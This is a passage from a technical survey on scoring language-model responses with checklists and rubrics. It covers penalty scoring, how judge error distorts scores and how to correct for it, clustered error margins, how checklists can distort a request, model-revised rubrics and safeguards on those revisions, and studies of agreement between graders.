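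*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) combines partial credit with penalties. For three of its five dimensions, a met criterion counts 1, a partly met one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5, with the total kept between 0 and 100. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3. Under this rule, including an uncertain fact raises the score on average only if the fact has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

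The wording of an item affects the score when some points are negative. Suppose a list has 10 points for content and 10 for sources, and a response earns half of the content points and invents no sources. If the source item is worded "avoids inventing sources" and is worth +10, the score is 15/20 = 75%. If it is worded "invents a source" and is worth −10, the score is 5/10 = 50%, although only the wording has changed. *PRBench* therefore also reports a version of the score that adjusts for the lowest score possible on each request. If the lowest possible score is set to 0% and the highest to 100%, the response gets 75% under both wordings.

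That adjustment gives a blank response too much credit. A blank response contains nothing invented, so it scores 50% after the adjustment, as it does under the positive wording. The plain negative wording correctly gives it 0.

### How grading errors add up

The formulas so far assume that every verdict is correct. Judge mistakes distort the all-must-pass score most, because a single wrong "no" fails the whole response.

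Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of met items as no, and its mistakes are independent. A response that meets all ten items on a list then has a 0.95¹⁰ = 60% chance of passing. On the 8-item hotel list, 66% of perfect responses would pass, and on the 21-item list only 34%. To pass 95% of perfect responses on a ten-item list, the judge could wrongly fail only about one met item in 200.

A judge's mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a response may get several checklist items wrong. If all the mistakes fell on the same 5% of responses, 95% of the perfect ones would pass. The actual pass rate depends on the judge, and an evaluator can find it by having people check some responses that failed on a single item.

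Relaxing the all-must-pass rule lets more perfect responses pass, but also more responses that break a requirement. If the judge also marks 20% of unmet items as yes, a response that breaks one of the ten requirements passes 13% of the time under all-must-pass. If the evaluator accepts at least nine yeses out of ten, that rises to 69%, while 91% of perfect responses pass.

DRFR is more forgiving because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for any share that a judge estimates from yes/no verdicts:

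observed score = (true score × share of met items marked yes) + ((1 − true score) × share of unmet items marked yes)

If a model truly meets 90% of the items and the judge has the error rates above, the observed score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%. This holds even if the judge's mistakes are not independent. A model that truly meets 80% also has an observed score of 80%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel exactly. A model that truly meets 50% has an observed score of 57.5%.

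The true gap between the first two models is 10 points, but the observed gap is 7.5. The judge shrinks every gap by the same factor, known as Youden's J:

J = share of met items marked yes + share of unmet items marked no − 1

Here J is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. J also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 84%, roughly what GPT-4o reached on the easier items of RUBRICEVAL, would shrink a 10-point gap to about 7 points.

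An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction:

corrected score = (observed score + share of unmet items marked no − 1) / J

In the example, (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 gives back 0.90. The error rates have to come from items that people have also graded, in a sample large enough to include plenty of failures.

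Fiedler warns against measuring the judge's error rates on one model's responses and applying them to another's. Suppose models A and B both meet 90% of the items, but B's responses sound so confident that the judge marks 60% of B's unmet items as yes, compared with 20% of A's. The observed scores are 0.875 for A and 0.915 for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.90 and 0.953, so the false gap grows from 4 points to more than 5.

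This also happens with real judges. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so it barely distinguished the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. In one case from this test, the shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The questions came from an exam, not a checklist, but the same formula applies.

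### Calculating the margin of error

A test set is a sample of the requests people might make, so every score has a margin of error even if the judge is perfect. InFoBench items from the same request share a topic, a response and often a cause of failure, so the benchmark's 2,250 items are not 2,250 independent observations. For example, a model that misunderstands a request may fail every item from it.

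FollowBench shows how strongly failures occur together. GPT-4 satisfied 72.3% of constraints at level 5. If the constraints were independent, it would have satisfied all five only 20% of the time (0.723⁵), but it did so 61.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over categories of different difficulty, and in one category the higher levels add misleading examples to the prompt instead of new requirements for the response. Even so, the gap is too large to safely assume independence.

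Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. For a checklist, the group is the request. The evaluator subtracts the expected number of yeses from the actual number for each request, squares the differences and adds them up:

95% margin for DRFR = 1.96 × √(sum of (y_i − DRFR × m_i)²) / (total number of items)

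Suppose a model answers 50 requests, each with ten checklist items, and fails 50 of the 500 items, for a DRFR of 0.90. Treating the items as independent gives a margin of ±2.6 points. If ten requests have five failures each and the other 40 have none, each perfect request adds (10 − 9)² = 1 to the sum and each of the other ten adds (5 − 9)² = 16. The sum is 200 and the margin is ±5.5 points, more than twice as wide. On existing benchmarks with grouped questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was between 1.1 and 3 times the naive one.

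The other two basic rules already produce one number per request. For the per-request mean, the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the request scores, divided by √N. For all-must-pass, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of requests that pass. If the test set contains several versions of a request, such as FollowBench's levels or XIFBench's translations, the group should include all of them.

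When two models answer the same requests, the evaluator should calculate the difference in score on each request, then the margin of error for the average difference. The same requests are usually hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels. If each model's score has a margin of ±5.5 points, the margin for the difference is ±7.8 when calculated from the separate scores. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across requests, the paired method reduces it to ±5.5. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered calculations.

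The scoring method can change which model ranks first. On CFBench, DeepSeek-V3 leads GPT-4o by 0.890 to 0.886 on the per-request mean, but GPT-4o leads by 0.653 to 0.648 on all-must-pass. The second gap is only five requests out of 1,000, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, so the reversal is not reliable evidence about either model.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of randomness in a model's responses, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In *MARCA*, a benchmark of web searches in English and Portuguese, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had each model answer 52 questions three times. Their error bars are the standard deviation of the three averages. One of Gemini 3 Flash's scores is 0.820 ± 0.005, which shows that the model scores about the same each time on these questions, but not how it would score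 on 52 others. If the question scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin from the choice of questions alone would be ±0.068.

None of these margins covers the judge's mistakes. If the evaluator corrects for them, the margin also has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Fiedler does this by drawing many random samples, with replacement, from both the test items and the human-graded items, and recalculating the result each time.

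### Choosing a rule

DRFR suits developers looking for weaknesses, because it is a pass rate they can also calculate separately for length, format or tone.

The per-request mean is usually the better choice for comparing models on the requests people actually send. Each request counts equally, however many items its checklist has, and an occasional grading mistake has little effect on the score. But the mean gives high scores to responses that are nearly right, even when they are useless to the person who asked.

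All-must-pass scoring fits tasks in which any breach makes the response unusable, such as writing a file that another program has to read. It works best with short lists that a program can check, since a fallible judge will fail many good responses on a long list. If only some breaches make the response unusable, CFBench's division into primary and secondary items is easier to explain than a set of weights. Negative points make sense where a false statement does more harm than an omission, as in medicine or law.

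The evaluator has to decide which items are essential and how many points each is worth, and should do so before grading any model. Otherwise the evaluator can pick a scoring rule that favors a particular model, as the example with two requests shows. Publishing the verdict on every item lets readers recalculate the scores under a different rule.

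## How a checklist can change what was asked

Accurate grading and a suitable scoring rule are of little use if the checklist items no longer describe what the user wanted. Part of the request may be lost when a person or a model splits it into items. The items may also require the wrong things, which could happen even without splitting. An evaluator can fix wrong items by rewriting them, but a loss caused by splitting might need a different way of grading.

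Suppose a hotel manager asks for a reply to a guest's complaint about noise, preferably under 150 words, that will make the guest want to come back. A checklist could change this request in four ways:

- Omission: no item covers the noise, so a reply that never mentions it can get full marks.
- Addition: an item requires the reply to offer a discount, which the manager never mentioned.
- Hardening: an item requires fewer than 150 words, so a good reply of 160 words fails.
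- Loss of the whole: the reply apologizes, mentions the noise and invites the guest back, but it reads like a form letter.

A checklist can also omit something the user didn't state. In cases from Zhang and colleagues, models' lists did not account for an impossible demand or a missing interest rate.

Omission, addition and hardening are faults in what the items require, and a grading standard written as a single paragraph could have the same faults. Loss of the whole has more to do with splitting the standard into items, because a reply can be unacceptable as a whole even when every part of it is acceptable.

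### Ten dull reviews that pass every item

Even a carefully written checklist can change what was asked, as the hotel-review request shows. Suppose a model writes "The room was good" for customer 1, "The room was nice" for customer 2, and the same sentence with "pleasant", "lovely" and "great" for customers 3 to 5. For the other five customers, it calls the room bad, poor, awful, dirty and unpleasant. Its summary reads, "Half of the guests liked their rooms and half did not. All of them judged the hotel by its rooms."

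This response has ten correctly labeled one-sentence reviews, five positive and five negative, and an accurate two-sentence summary. It gets a yes on all eight items from Qin and colleagues. But the reviews aren't realistic, so a manager who wanted them for staff training would have to ask again.

An item that looks at one review at a time can't catch a lack of variety across the reviews. But an item can cover the whole response, such as "Do the reviews describe different experiences?" That question is still atomic because it tests one condition. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the list-writing model to write criteria on how the parts of a response fit together, rather than just checking whether A or B is mentioned. Such criteria include whether a passage advances the task and whether later content continues what came before. A yes/no checklist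 can therefore cover qualities of the whole response. It is more likely to miss them when the writer makes one item for each phrase in the request, since no phrase in the hotel request mentions variety.

Adding the item on variety is also risky, because the user never explicitly asked for it. When Tkachenko and colleagues have a model fill gaps in a list, they tell it to reject any requirement that doesn't trace back to the user's words, and any vague stylistic requirement that the user didn't make concrete. These rules guard against unrequested additions, but they would probably exclude the item on variety too. The more permissive prompt in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) allows "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". A model following it could add the item on variety, but it could just as easily require every review to mention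 breakfast.

### The same items in three forms

To separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the items' content, an experiment has to keep the items fixed and change how the judge receives them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with security reports. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one environment, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the storage account holding the folder keeps no record of who reads them. The inventory also lists minor gaps that a correct report may leave out, such as the lack of locks on the storage accounts.

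The main test used two correct reports and four flawed ones for each environment, or 24 correct and 48 flawed in total. Each flawed report had one fault: it missed a planted problem, invented a problem, attributed a real problem to the wrong account, or exaggerated the danger. The group knew which reports should pass because it had planted the faults.

The group wrote six items by hand for each environment, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from the inventory alone. The judge received each set of items as a list, as a paragraph and as a set of scales. With the list, it answered yes or no to every item, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. With the paragraph, it read the items as continuous text and gave one verdict. With the scales, it scored each item from 1 to 5, and a report passed if every score was at least 4. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed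 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge.

| Form | Hand-written items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no list | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Scales | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Every flawed report failed with both sets of items in all three forms. The pass rate for correct reports varied little with the form but differed by about 90 points between the two sets of items. The choice of judge also mattered little. With the yes/no list, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports on the hand-written items and 0% to 4.2% on the generated ones. All three are Claude models, so judges from other developers might differ more.

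The greater number of generated items doesn't explain the gap. Only 20.8% of correct reports passed even when the checklist was limited to the four generated items that Opus ranked as most important. Increasing the number of hand-written items from two to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100% without failing any more correct ones.

The generated items were strict mainly because they required content that a correct report didn't need. For the payroll environment, Opus's items required the report to recommend closing the folder to the public, to mention that logging was also off on a second account, and to note the missing locks or another minor gap. The correct reports did none of this, and they only had to identify the problems, not explain how to fix them.

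Opus had no reliable way of knowing this, however. Its instructions were to write items that would show whether a findings report was correct, but they didn't specify what a correct report could leave out, and the inventory didn't mark the minor gaps as optional. The hand-written items had a large advantage because their author wrote them to match the planted problems, so it isn't surprising that they passed nearly every correct report. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the items can matter far more than their form, but it isn't a fair comparison of human and model authors.

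Removing the checklist caused a different failure, in which the judges passed most of the reports that missed a planted problem. When asked only whether a report was correct, Sonnet passed all of these flawed reports, Haiku passed 83.3% and Opus passed 75.0%. All three also passed every correct report. A judge given a broad instruction can fail to check a requirement that the instruction was meant to cover.

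The judges disagreed when they used a general quality scale. They rated each report from 1 to 5 on whether its claims were supported, whether it was complete and whether a reader could act on it. When a pass required top scores, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Specific checklist items leave less room for judges to apply different standards.

### Allowing one "no"

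Asgari and colleagues also tested a shorter generated draft, with 4 to 10 items per environment, on a larger set of 108 reports, 36 of them correct. Only 5.6% of the correct reports passed when every item needed a "yes", but 69.4% passed when one "no" was allowed, which means that 23 of the 36 had failed exactly one item.

The relaxed rule, which allows one "no", doesn't help when a correct report fails several unnecessary items. In the payroll environment, two of the correct reports each failed three of the draft's items, so they would still fail under this rule.

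The group doesn't report how many flawed reports the relaxed rule let through, and there could be many. On the hand-written list for the payroll environment, the judge caught five flawed reports, but four of them failed only one item, so allowing one "no" would have passed them. Deleting an item nobody asked for avoids this problem.

An evaluator could easily miss that a list is too strict, because many test sets consist mostly of responses with planted flaws. The generated draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports but also failed nearly every correct one. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52%, about the same as guessing, on a balanced set. Reporting the pass rate for correct responses separately makes the problem obvious.

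### When splitting did make a difference

The form of the checklist mattered much more on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries and answers in which people have marked statements that the source doesn't support. Asgari and colleagues took 160 of these responses, 80 of them faithful to the source, and had Opus write ten items that could apply to any response. The judge passed 41.2% of the faithful responses when the items were a yes/no list, 75.0% when the same items were written as a paragraph, and 80.6% when it had no items at all.

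The strictest item ruled out conclusions and inferences that go beyond what the source "directly supports". It failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. One question was why Oracle has two chief executives. According to the passages, the founder stepped down and two people replaced him, and one response gave this as the reason. The judge failed the response on this item, although the human annotators had accepted it. The standard that Opus worked from allowed claims that the source directly implies, so the judge was enforcing a stricter standard. The checklist made this hardening decisive because one disputed inference was enough to fail a response.

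Asgari and colleagues attribute the gap between the two forms to how the answers are combined, because a judge given a paragraph can pass a good response despite a borderline inference. That is plausible, but the paragraph also changes how the judge reads the items. Grading the ten items separately but passing responses with one or two noes would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Asgari and colleagues also don't report a catch rate for the paragraph, so it may have passed more unfaithful responses too.

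Adding checklist items did less harm on SummEdits, a collection of conversation summaries labeled by people. With no items, the judge passed 91.1% of the accurate summaries and rejected 76.0% of the inaccurate ones. With a list of ten items, it passed 76.7% and rejected 83.6%. These items rarely required anything that an accurate summary lacked.

Evidence from a related task also suggests that the effect of splitting depends on the material. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that label an answer as a whole with judges that first break it into parts. On one dataset, four judges were 14.5 to 33.0 percentage points more accurate on partly supported answers when they labeled the whole answer. On another dataset, every judge was at least as accurate when it split the answer. These judges split the answer rather than the request, so the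 result applies only indirectly to checklists.

### Giving each item credit and blame

To find the items that cause trouble, Asgari and colleagues have people label a sample of responses as pass or fail. They then calculate how much each item contributed to the correct and incorrect failures under all-must-pass scoring. If a response fails several items, those items share the responsibility equally:

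an item's share of a failed response = 1 / (number of items that the response failed)

An item gets a share of 0 for any response that passed it. An item's catch credit is the sum of its shares over the flawed responses. Its blame for false fails, which are correct responses that fail the checklist, is the sum of its shares over the correct responses.

The equal split comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Suppose a response fails two items, and we build the checklist by adding all its items one by one in random order. Whichever of the two comes first changes the verdict from pass to fail, and the other changes nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so each gets 1/2. Calculating a Shapley value exactly usually means examining a huge number of combinations, but here it takes only one division per failed response.

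The table below presents the group's worked example as a hotel-review task with four items:

- A: Is each review just one sentence long?
- B: Are there exactly ten reviews?
- C: Are five reviews positive and five negative?
- D: Does each review mention breakfast?

The user never asked for breakfast.

| Response | Correct label | Items failed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
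| 2 | Fail | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fail | B, C, D | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Pass | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Pass | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch credit | | | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Blame | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed responses caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of false fails. Response 1 fails only item A, so this catch is called unique, and deleting A would let a flawed response pass. Deleting item D would let the correct response 4 pass without losing any catches, because response 3 also fails B and C.

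Items B and C have no unique catches, so the evaluator could delete either one without changing any verdict. But if both are deleted, response 3 fails only item D, which the evaluator also wants to remove. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the credits after each change. An item that scores 0 may still be useful, because the sample may not contain the flaw it is meant to catch.

Of the 108 security reports, 36 were correct. The 92 items in the generated draft together failed 34 of those 36, while the 72 hand-written items had failed only one.

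### Models that revise their own lists

A common way to improve a checklist is to have a model review it. Asgari and colleagues told models to look for ambiguity, gaps, items that another judge might misread, and flaws that no item would catch. The models revised the lists for up to four rounds without seeing any human labels.

The group used two starting points for the security reports, the hand-written list and the generated draft after Opus had revised it once using 36 labeled reports. That revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80%, and the checklist still caught every incorrect report it had caught before. The labels showed that advice on fixing problems was optional. Opus also added an open item on whether the report covered every other real weakness in the inventory.

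To test that open item, the group added one more weakness to each inventory and hid it from the models revising the lists. A previously correct report now had an omission that the list's author hadn't anticipated. The table shows the results after four rounds.

| Revision | Hand-written list: correct reports passed | Label-taught list: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 100% |
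| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of items fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written list became too strict because the models added requirements. At the start, one item across the 12 environments required advice on fixing a problem. After Opus revised the list four times, 13 items did. In the payroll environment, the revised list also required the report to mention both logging on the second account and at least one minor gap, so all three correct reports failed.

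The label-taught list had the opposite problem. Opus deleted the open item in nearly every environment, labeling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. Sonnet usually kept the item but replaced its open wording with a list of weaknesses it already had information about. In several environments, Haiku wrote the expected answer into the item. None of the models had information about the extra weakness, so only the open item could catch its omission.

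The credit calculation shows that the revisions removed many useful items. Across the 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had caught a failure that no other item caught, and only 2 had contributed to a false fail.

Having Opus write its own tests didn't reveal the problem. In a separate trial, Opus wrote 72 test reports and recorded the verdict it expected for each. A judge using Opus's list matched at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. But Opus had written the good reports to its own standard, so they included advice on fixing problems. Under the list, 94% of the reports that were actually correct still failed.

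The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, learning from labeled examples raised the pass rate for held-out faithful responses from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of unlabeled review then lowered it to 46.4%. The annotators had tolerated slips in minor details, but Opus classified these as errors and removed the exemption. On SummEdits, one round of review lowered the pass rate for accurate summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%.

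Automatic revision doesn't always make a list worse. The Rubricon method of Tkachenko and colleagues improved agreement with experts' rankings, but it compared responses from strong and weak models instead of relying only on a model's opinion of the list. The preference for advice on fixing problems may be specific to Claude, which did all the revising in the security tests. The samples are also small, with 36 correct reports and 12 unanticipated omissions, and most revision conditions ran only once. A difference of a few points could therefore be noise, but a fall from 97% to 6% is far too large to be noise.

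### Safeguards

Asgari and colleagues suggest treating a revised checklist like a change to a computer program, which someone has to test before accepting it. They compared four rules:

- The regression rule accepts the whole revision only if results on labeled reports stay nearly the same.
- The freeze rule protects items that came from people or from human labels, and blocks new items that fail more than half of all reports.
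- The credit rule blocks the deletion of an item with a unique catch and the addition of an item with any blame. It also rejects rewrites that cause a false fail or lose a unique catch.
- The combined rule applies both the freeze rule and the credit rule.

The regression rule usually rejected harmful revisions, but it missed damage that didn't affect the labeled reports. It accepted one revision that lowered the share of correct reports that passed in other environments from 95.8% to 70.8%. The freeze rule kept the open item but allowed some new items that failed a minority of correct reports.

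The credit rule kept the lists from becoming much stricter, but it allowed the open item to be deleted. Each environment had only one unanticipated omission, and the test excluded a report's own label when deciding how to grade it, so no remaining labeled report showed that the open item was useful.

The combined rule worked best. In 9 of the 10 series without the delete-only limit, the results stayed within five points of the starting list's. In the other series, the software misclassified a rewritten item as new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. The combined rule also kept the RAGTruth list at 71.4%, but on SummEdits it recovered only about half of the loss. Much of what had been learned from the SummEdits labels was in clauses within items, which the freeze only partly protected.

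The group recommends that models revising a checklist without supervision should only delete or merge items, which is safer than letting them add requirements. Even so, on SummEdits, deleting and merging lowered the share of accurate summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, because merging produced longer items with more ways to fail.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a safeguard that needs no labeled responses. Each generated item must include an exact quotation from the task, and the list is final before the evaluator sees any model's work. This should block many additions, such as a discount in the reply to the hotel guest. But the writer could still quote "preferably under 150 words" and then treat it as a strict limit. The rule also can't detect missing items, and it would exclude the item on varied reviews because the user didn't mention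 variety. People's verdicts on a few dozen responses can expose all of these problems if the sample includes responses where they occur.

### Nine faults and a test for detecting them

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of checklists. Three experts criticized 85 lists from five sources, and GPT-5.2 suggested categories that the experts then revised. The April 2026 version has eight categories, and a later version, retitled *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, has nine.

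| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing criteria | The user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the items cover only tone and grammar |
| Misaligned | A haiku must include five academic citations |
| Rigid | A program must use one particular library when others would also work |
| Redundant | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" are separate items |
| Hackable | A recommendation needs ten pros and ten cons, which don't have to be relevant |
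| Miscalibrated weighting | A decision memo gets 5 points for its filename and 1 for the right recommendation |
| Subjective | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the grader has no answer key |
| Non-atomic | One item requires a summary to be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |

Missing criteria are omissions, misaligned items are close to additions, and rigid items are close to hardening. Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic items make grading less consistent. Redundancy and poor weighting change how much a requirement counts, even if the user wanted every item. Loss of the whole has no category of its own. The closest is "hackable", which applies if a poor response could easily get full marks, as the ten dull reviews do.

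The April version also counted how often each fault occurs. The experts marked 63.2% of the human-written lists as misaligned or rigid, compared with 20.0% of the generated lists. This seems to contradict the security-report results, where the generated items demanded too much, but the samples are small (the percentages match 12 of 19 human lists and 6 of 30 generated ones) and the lists came from different collections of requests. The experts also agreed less often on this category than on any other. Human authors can write overly strict lists too, particularly when they don't have to check them against responses that should pass.

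For the later version, Qi and colleagues tested whether software could detect the faults. They started with 60 expert-written checklists for professional and computing tasks, then had a program or a language model damage copies of them, for example by deleting items, merging them, or replacing a substantive requirement with a keyword to look for. They planted 720 faults of eight kinds and tested poor weighting separately.

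They then calculated 17 measurements for each list, including the number of items, how much the items overlapped and how essential each one seemed. A simple statistical classifier using these measurements identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked to name the fault directly and 12.5% for guessing. Each damaged list had only one kind of planted fault, and lists with several overlapping faults would probably be harder to diagnose.

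The average relevance of a list was a misleading measurement because it rose when items were merged. A merged item covers more of the task than either original, so training a model to write lists with high average relevance could produce items that aren't atomic.

To measure how essential an item is, the group used a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.5 with different job descriptions. For a review of emergency heart care, for instance, the roles included a medical director, a cardiologist and a paramedic. A standard formula from personnel testing turns the panel's answers into a score:

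content validity ratio = (number who call the item essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If four of the five call an item essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. If only one does, it is −0.6.

The group then compared these ratings with the weights that human experts had given the items. Across 48 lists, the average correlation between the two was only 0.195. In 10 of those lists, the experts tended to give more weight to items that the panel considered less essential. The group couldn't calculate a correlation for another 12 lists because the panel had rated every item in each list the same.

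The 10 reversed lists may contain real weighting mistakes, but the evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.5, playing five roles, and it could be wrong about what matters in emergency medicine or another profession. Qi and colleagues repeated part of the study with three other models, which also rated hackable, rigid and misaligned lists much lower, but they didn't recheck the experts' weights. Practitioners in each field would have to rate the items to show whether the experts or the model had misjudged them.

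## Checklist scores compared with overall judgments

Writing and checking a good checklist takes much longer than asking a grader how good a response is. Evaluators expect the extra work to give a better result, but researchers have meant different things by "better".

Suppose the hotel manager has two sets of ten reviews and wants to use one to train her reception staff. She could prefer one grading method to another for any of these reasons:

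- Agreement: different graders reach the same result when they use it.
- Preference: its scores favor the set that people would choose after reading both.
- Purpose: its scores favor the set that trains the staff better.

A method can get graders to agree without identifying the set that people prefer or that teaches the staff more. For example, three graders who rank the sets by word count will agree perfectly, but people may prefer the shorter set, and the staff may learn more from it.

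### Agreement between InFoBench's experts

The best-known result in favor of checklists concerns agreement among graders. For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues had three experts in language processing grade five models' responses to 50 requests. The experts rated each response from 1 to 5 before answering its checklist items, so that the items couldn't influence the ratings.

To compare the two methods on the same terms, they turned each expert's grades into comparisons between models. For every request and pair of models, each expert's grades gave a win to one model or the other, or a tie. The table shows how well the three experts agreed on these outcomes, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

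| Requests | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Checklist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 0.241 | 0.537 | 0.296 |
| 25 hard | 0.302 | 0.493 | 0.191 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.248 |

Agreement rose from "fair" to "moderate" on the usual scale. According to the paper's introduction, the gain was largest on the hard requests, but the paper's figures show a larger gain on the easy ones.

The experts agreed more on checklist scores partly because they shared one list. To rate a response overall, each expert had to decide what a good response needed, whereas the list already specified this. For example, three careful experts would give the same checklist score to the ten dull hotel reviews that meet all eight items. But one might rate the response 5 because it meets every stated condition, and another might rate it 3 because nobody could train staff with it. This disagreement remains unresolved,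 but the checklist scores don't show it. If each expert had written a separate list, the scores would have shown whether they also agreed on what to require.

Turning the grades into wins, ties and losses also affects the comparison. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference can turn a tie into a win. If three experts rate a pair of responses 4 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 4, they produce all three outcomes, although their ratings of each response never differ by more than a point. A checklist score can hide larger disagreements. If one expert fails response A on length and response B on tone, while another fails A on tone and B on length, both record a tie at seven items out of eight even though they disagree about every fault. The conversion helps the ratings in one respect, because a strict expert and a lenient one count as agreeing if they put the responses in the same order.

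The kappa of 0.532 therefore measures agreement about which response scored higher. Agreement on the individual items could be higher or lower.

The experts answered the checklist items after reading and rating every response, and this order may also have affected the results. The second reading may have made their answers more careful, or their first impressions may have influenced those answers. Having half of the experts start with the checklist would have tested this. Even so, a gap of 0.25 is large, and it is reasonable to conclude that a shared list helps experts agree on which response is better. The experiment didn't test whether the list led them to the response that people would prefer or find more useful.

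### Agreement between models and between experts

More recent evidence on agreement comes from language-model judges. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 biomedical research questions that scientists have not yet answered, so there is no answer key. A model writes five to eight criteria for each question, and every judge uses the same fixed list. For example, one question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A response must name a particular protein mechanism as a target, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that any is proven. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge can give it full, half or no credit.

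Before using these lists, Jeong had judges score responses separately on a few general, loosely defined dimensions. The correlation between different judges' rankings of the responses was 0.35, and it rose to 0.82 with the fixed lists. However, the earlier method did not ask for a single overall judgment. The change also replaced a continuous scale with three possible verdicts per criterion, so the lists may not account for all of the gain.

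Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with human experts' grades, which could help reveal mistakes in the checklists. The model that wrote the criteria could consult a reference answer, also written by a model, and Jeong estimates that about 74% of the citations in those answers don't support the claims attached to them. The answers served only as background, but if a mistake from one of them reached a checklist, every judge would apply it and agreement among the judges would stay high.

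In another check in the same paper, two models agreed with each other more than with people. The models, which came from different developers, judged whether cited papers supported the claims in a response, and their kappa was 0.755. When people without biomedical expertise checked a sample, their kappa with the two models was only 0.29 and 0.51. These people may have been wrong, but the agreement between the models doesn't show that the models were right.

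Experts can also disagree about individual checklist items. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four planners graded the same 190 items, and the average kappa between them was only 0.43. Some of the items were faulty, and the benchmark's developers afterward reworded five and corrected 13 negative ones for which a yes counted in the wrong direction.

### Checklists as an aid to overall judgment

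On RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that judges with human-written checklists chose the response people preferred far more often than judges without a checklist. However, the benchmark's response pairs were unusually misleading. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues asked more generally whether a judge needs a checklist at all in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025).

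They had GPT-4o write lists in six ways. The table gives the average number of items for the two collections of requests they used.

| Method | How GPT-4o writes the list | LLMBar | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Precise questions on the essential requirements, using the request's own wording | 4.63 | 4.90 |
| Specify | The same, with possible answers in mind | 5.05 | 5.32 |
| Half length | Half as many items as the baseline list | 2.27 | 2.46 |
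| Extra length | One and a half times as many | 6.98 | 7.34 |
| Self-refine | GPT-4o criticizes the baseline list and rewrites it | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Ticking | The prompt from TICK, an earlier method, without its examples | 4.92 | 5.30 |

LLMBar has 885 pairs of responses, some of them deliberately misleading, in which people have marked the better response. Its annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. From InFoBench, the group took the 250 responses that the three experts had rated from 1 to 5, and treated the average rating, rounded to a whole number, as correct. Half of the study therefore compares checklists with ratings on which Qin and colleagues' experts had agreed little.

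Eight judges, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, graded the responses. Without a checklist, a judge gave its reasons and then a verdict. With one, it answered each item with yes, no or "not applicable" and then gave an overall verdict. The experiment tests whether answering a checklist improves a judge's overall judgment. It doesn't directly test scores such as DRFR, because the group never calculated a score from the answers.

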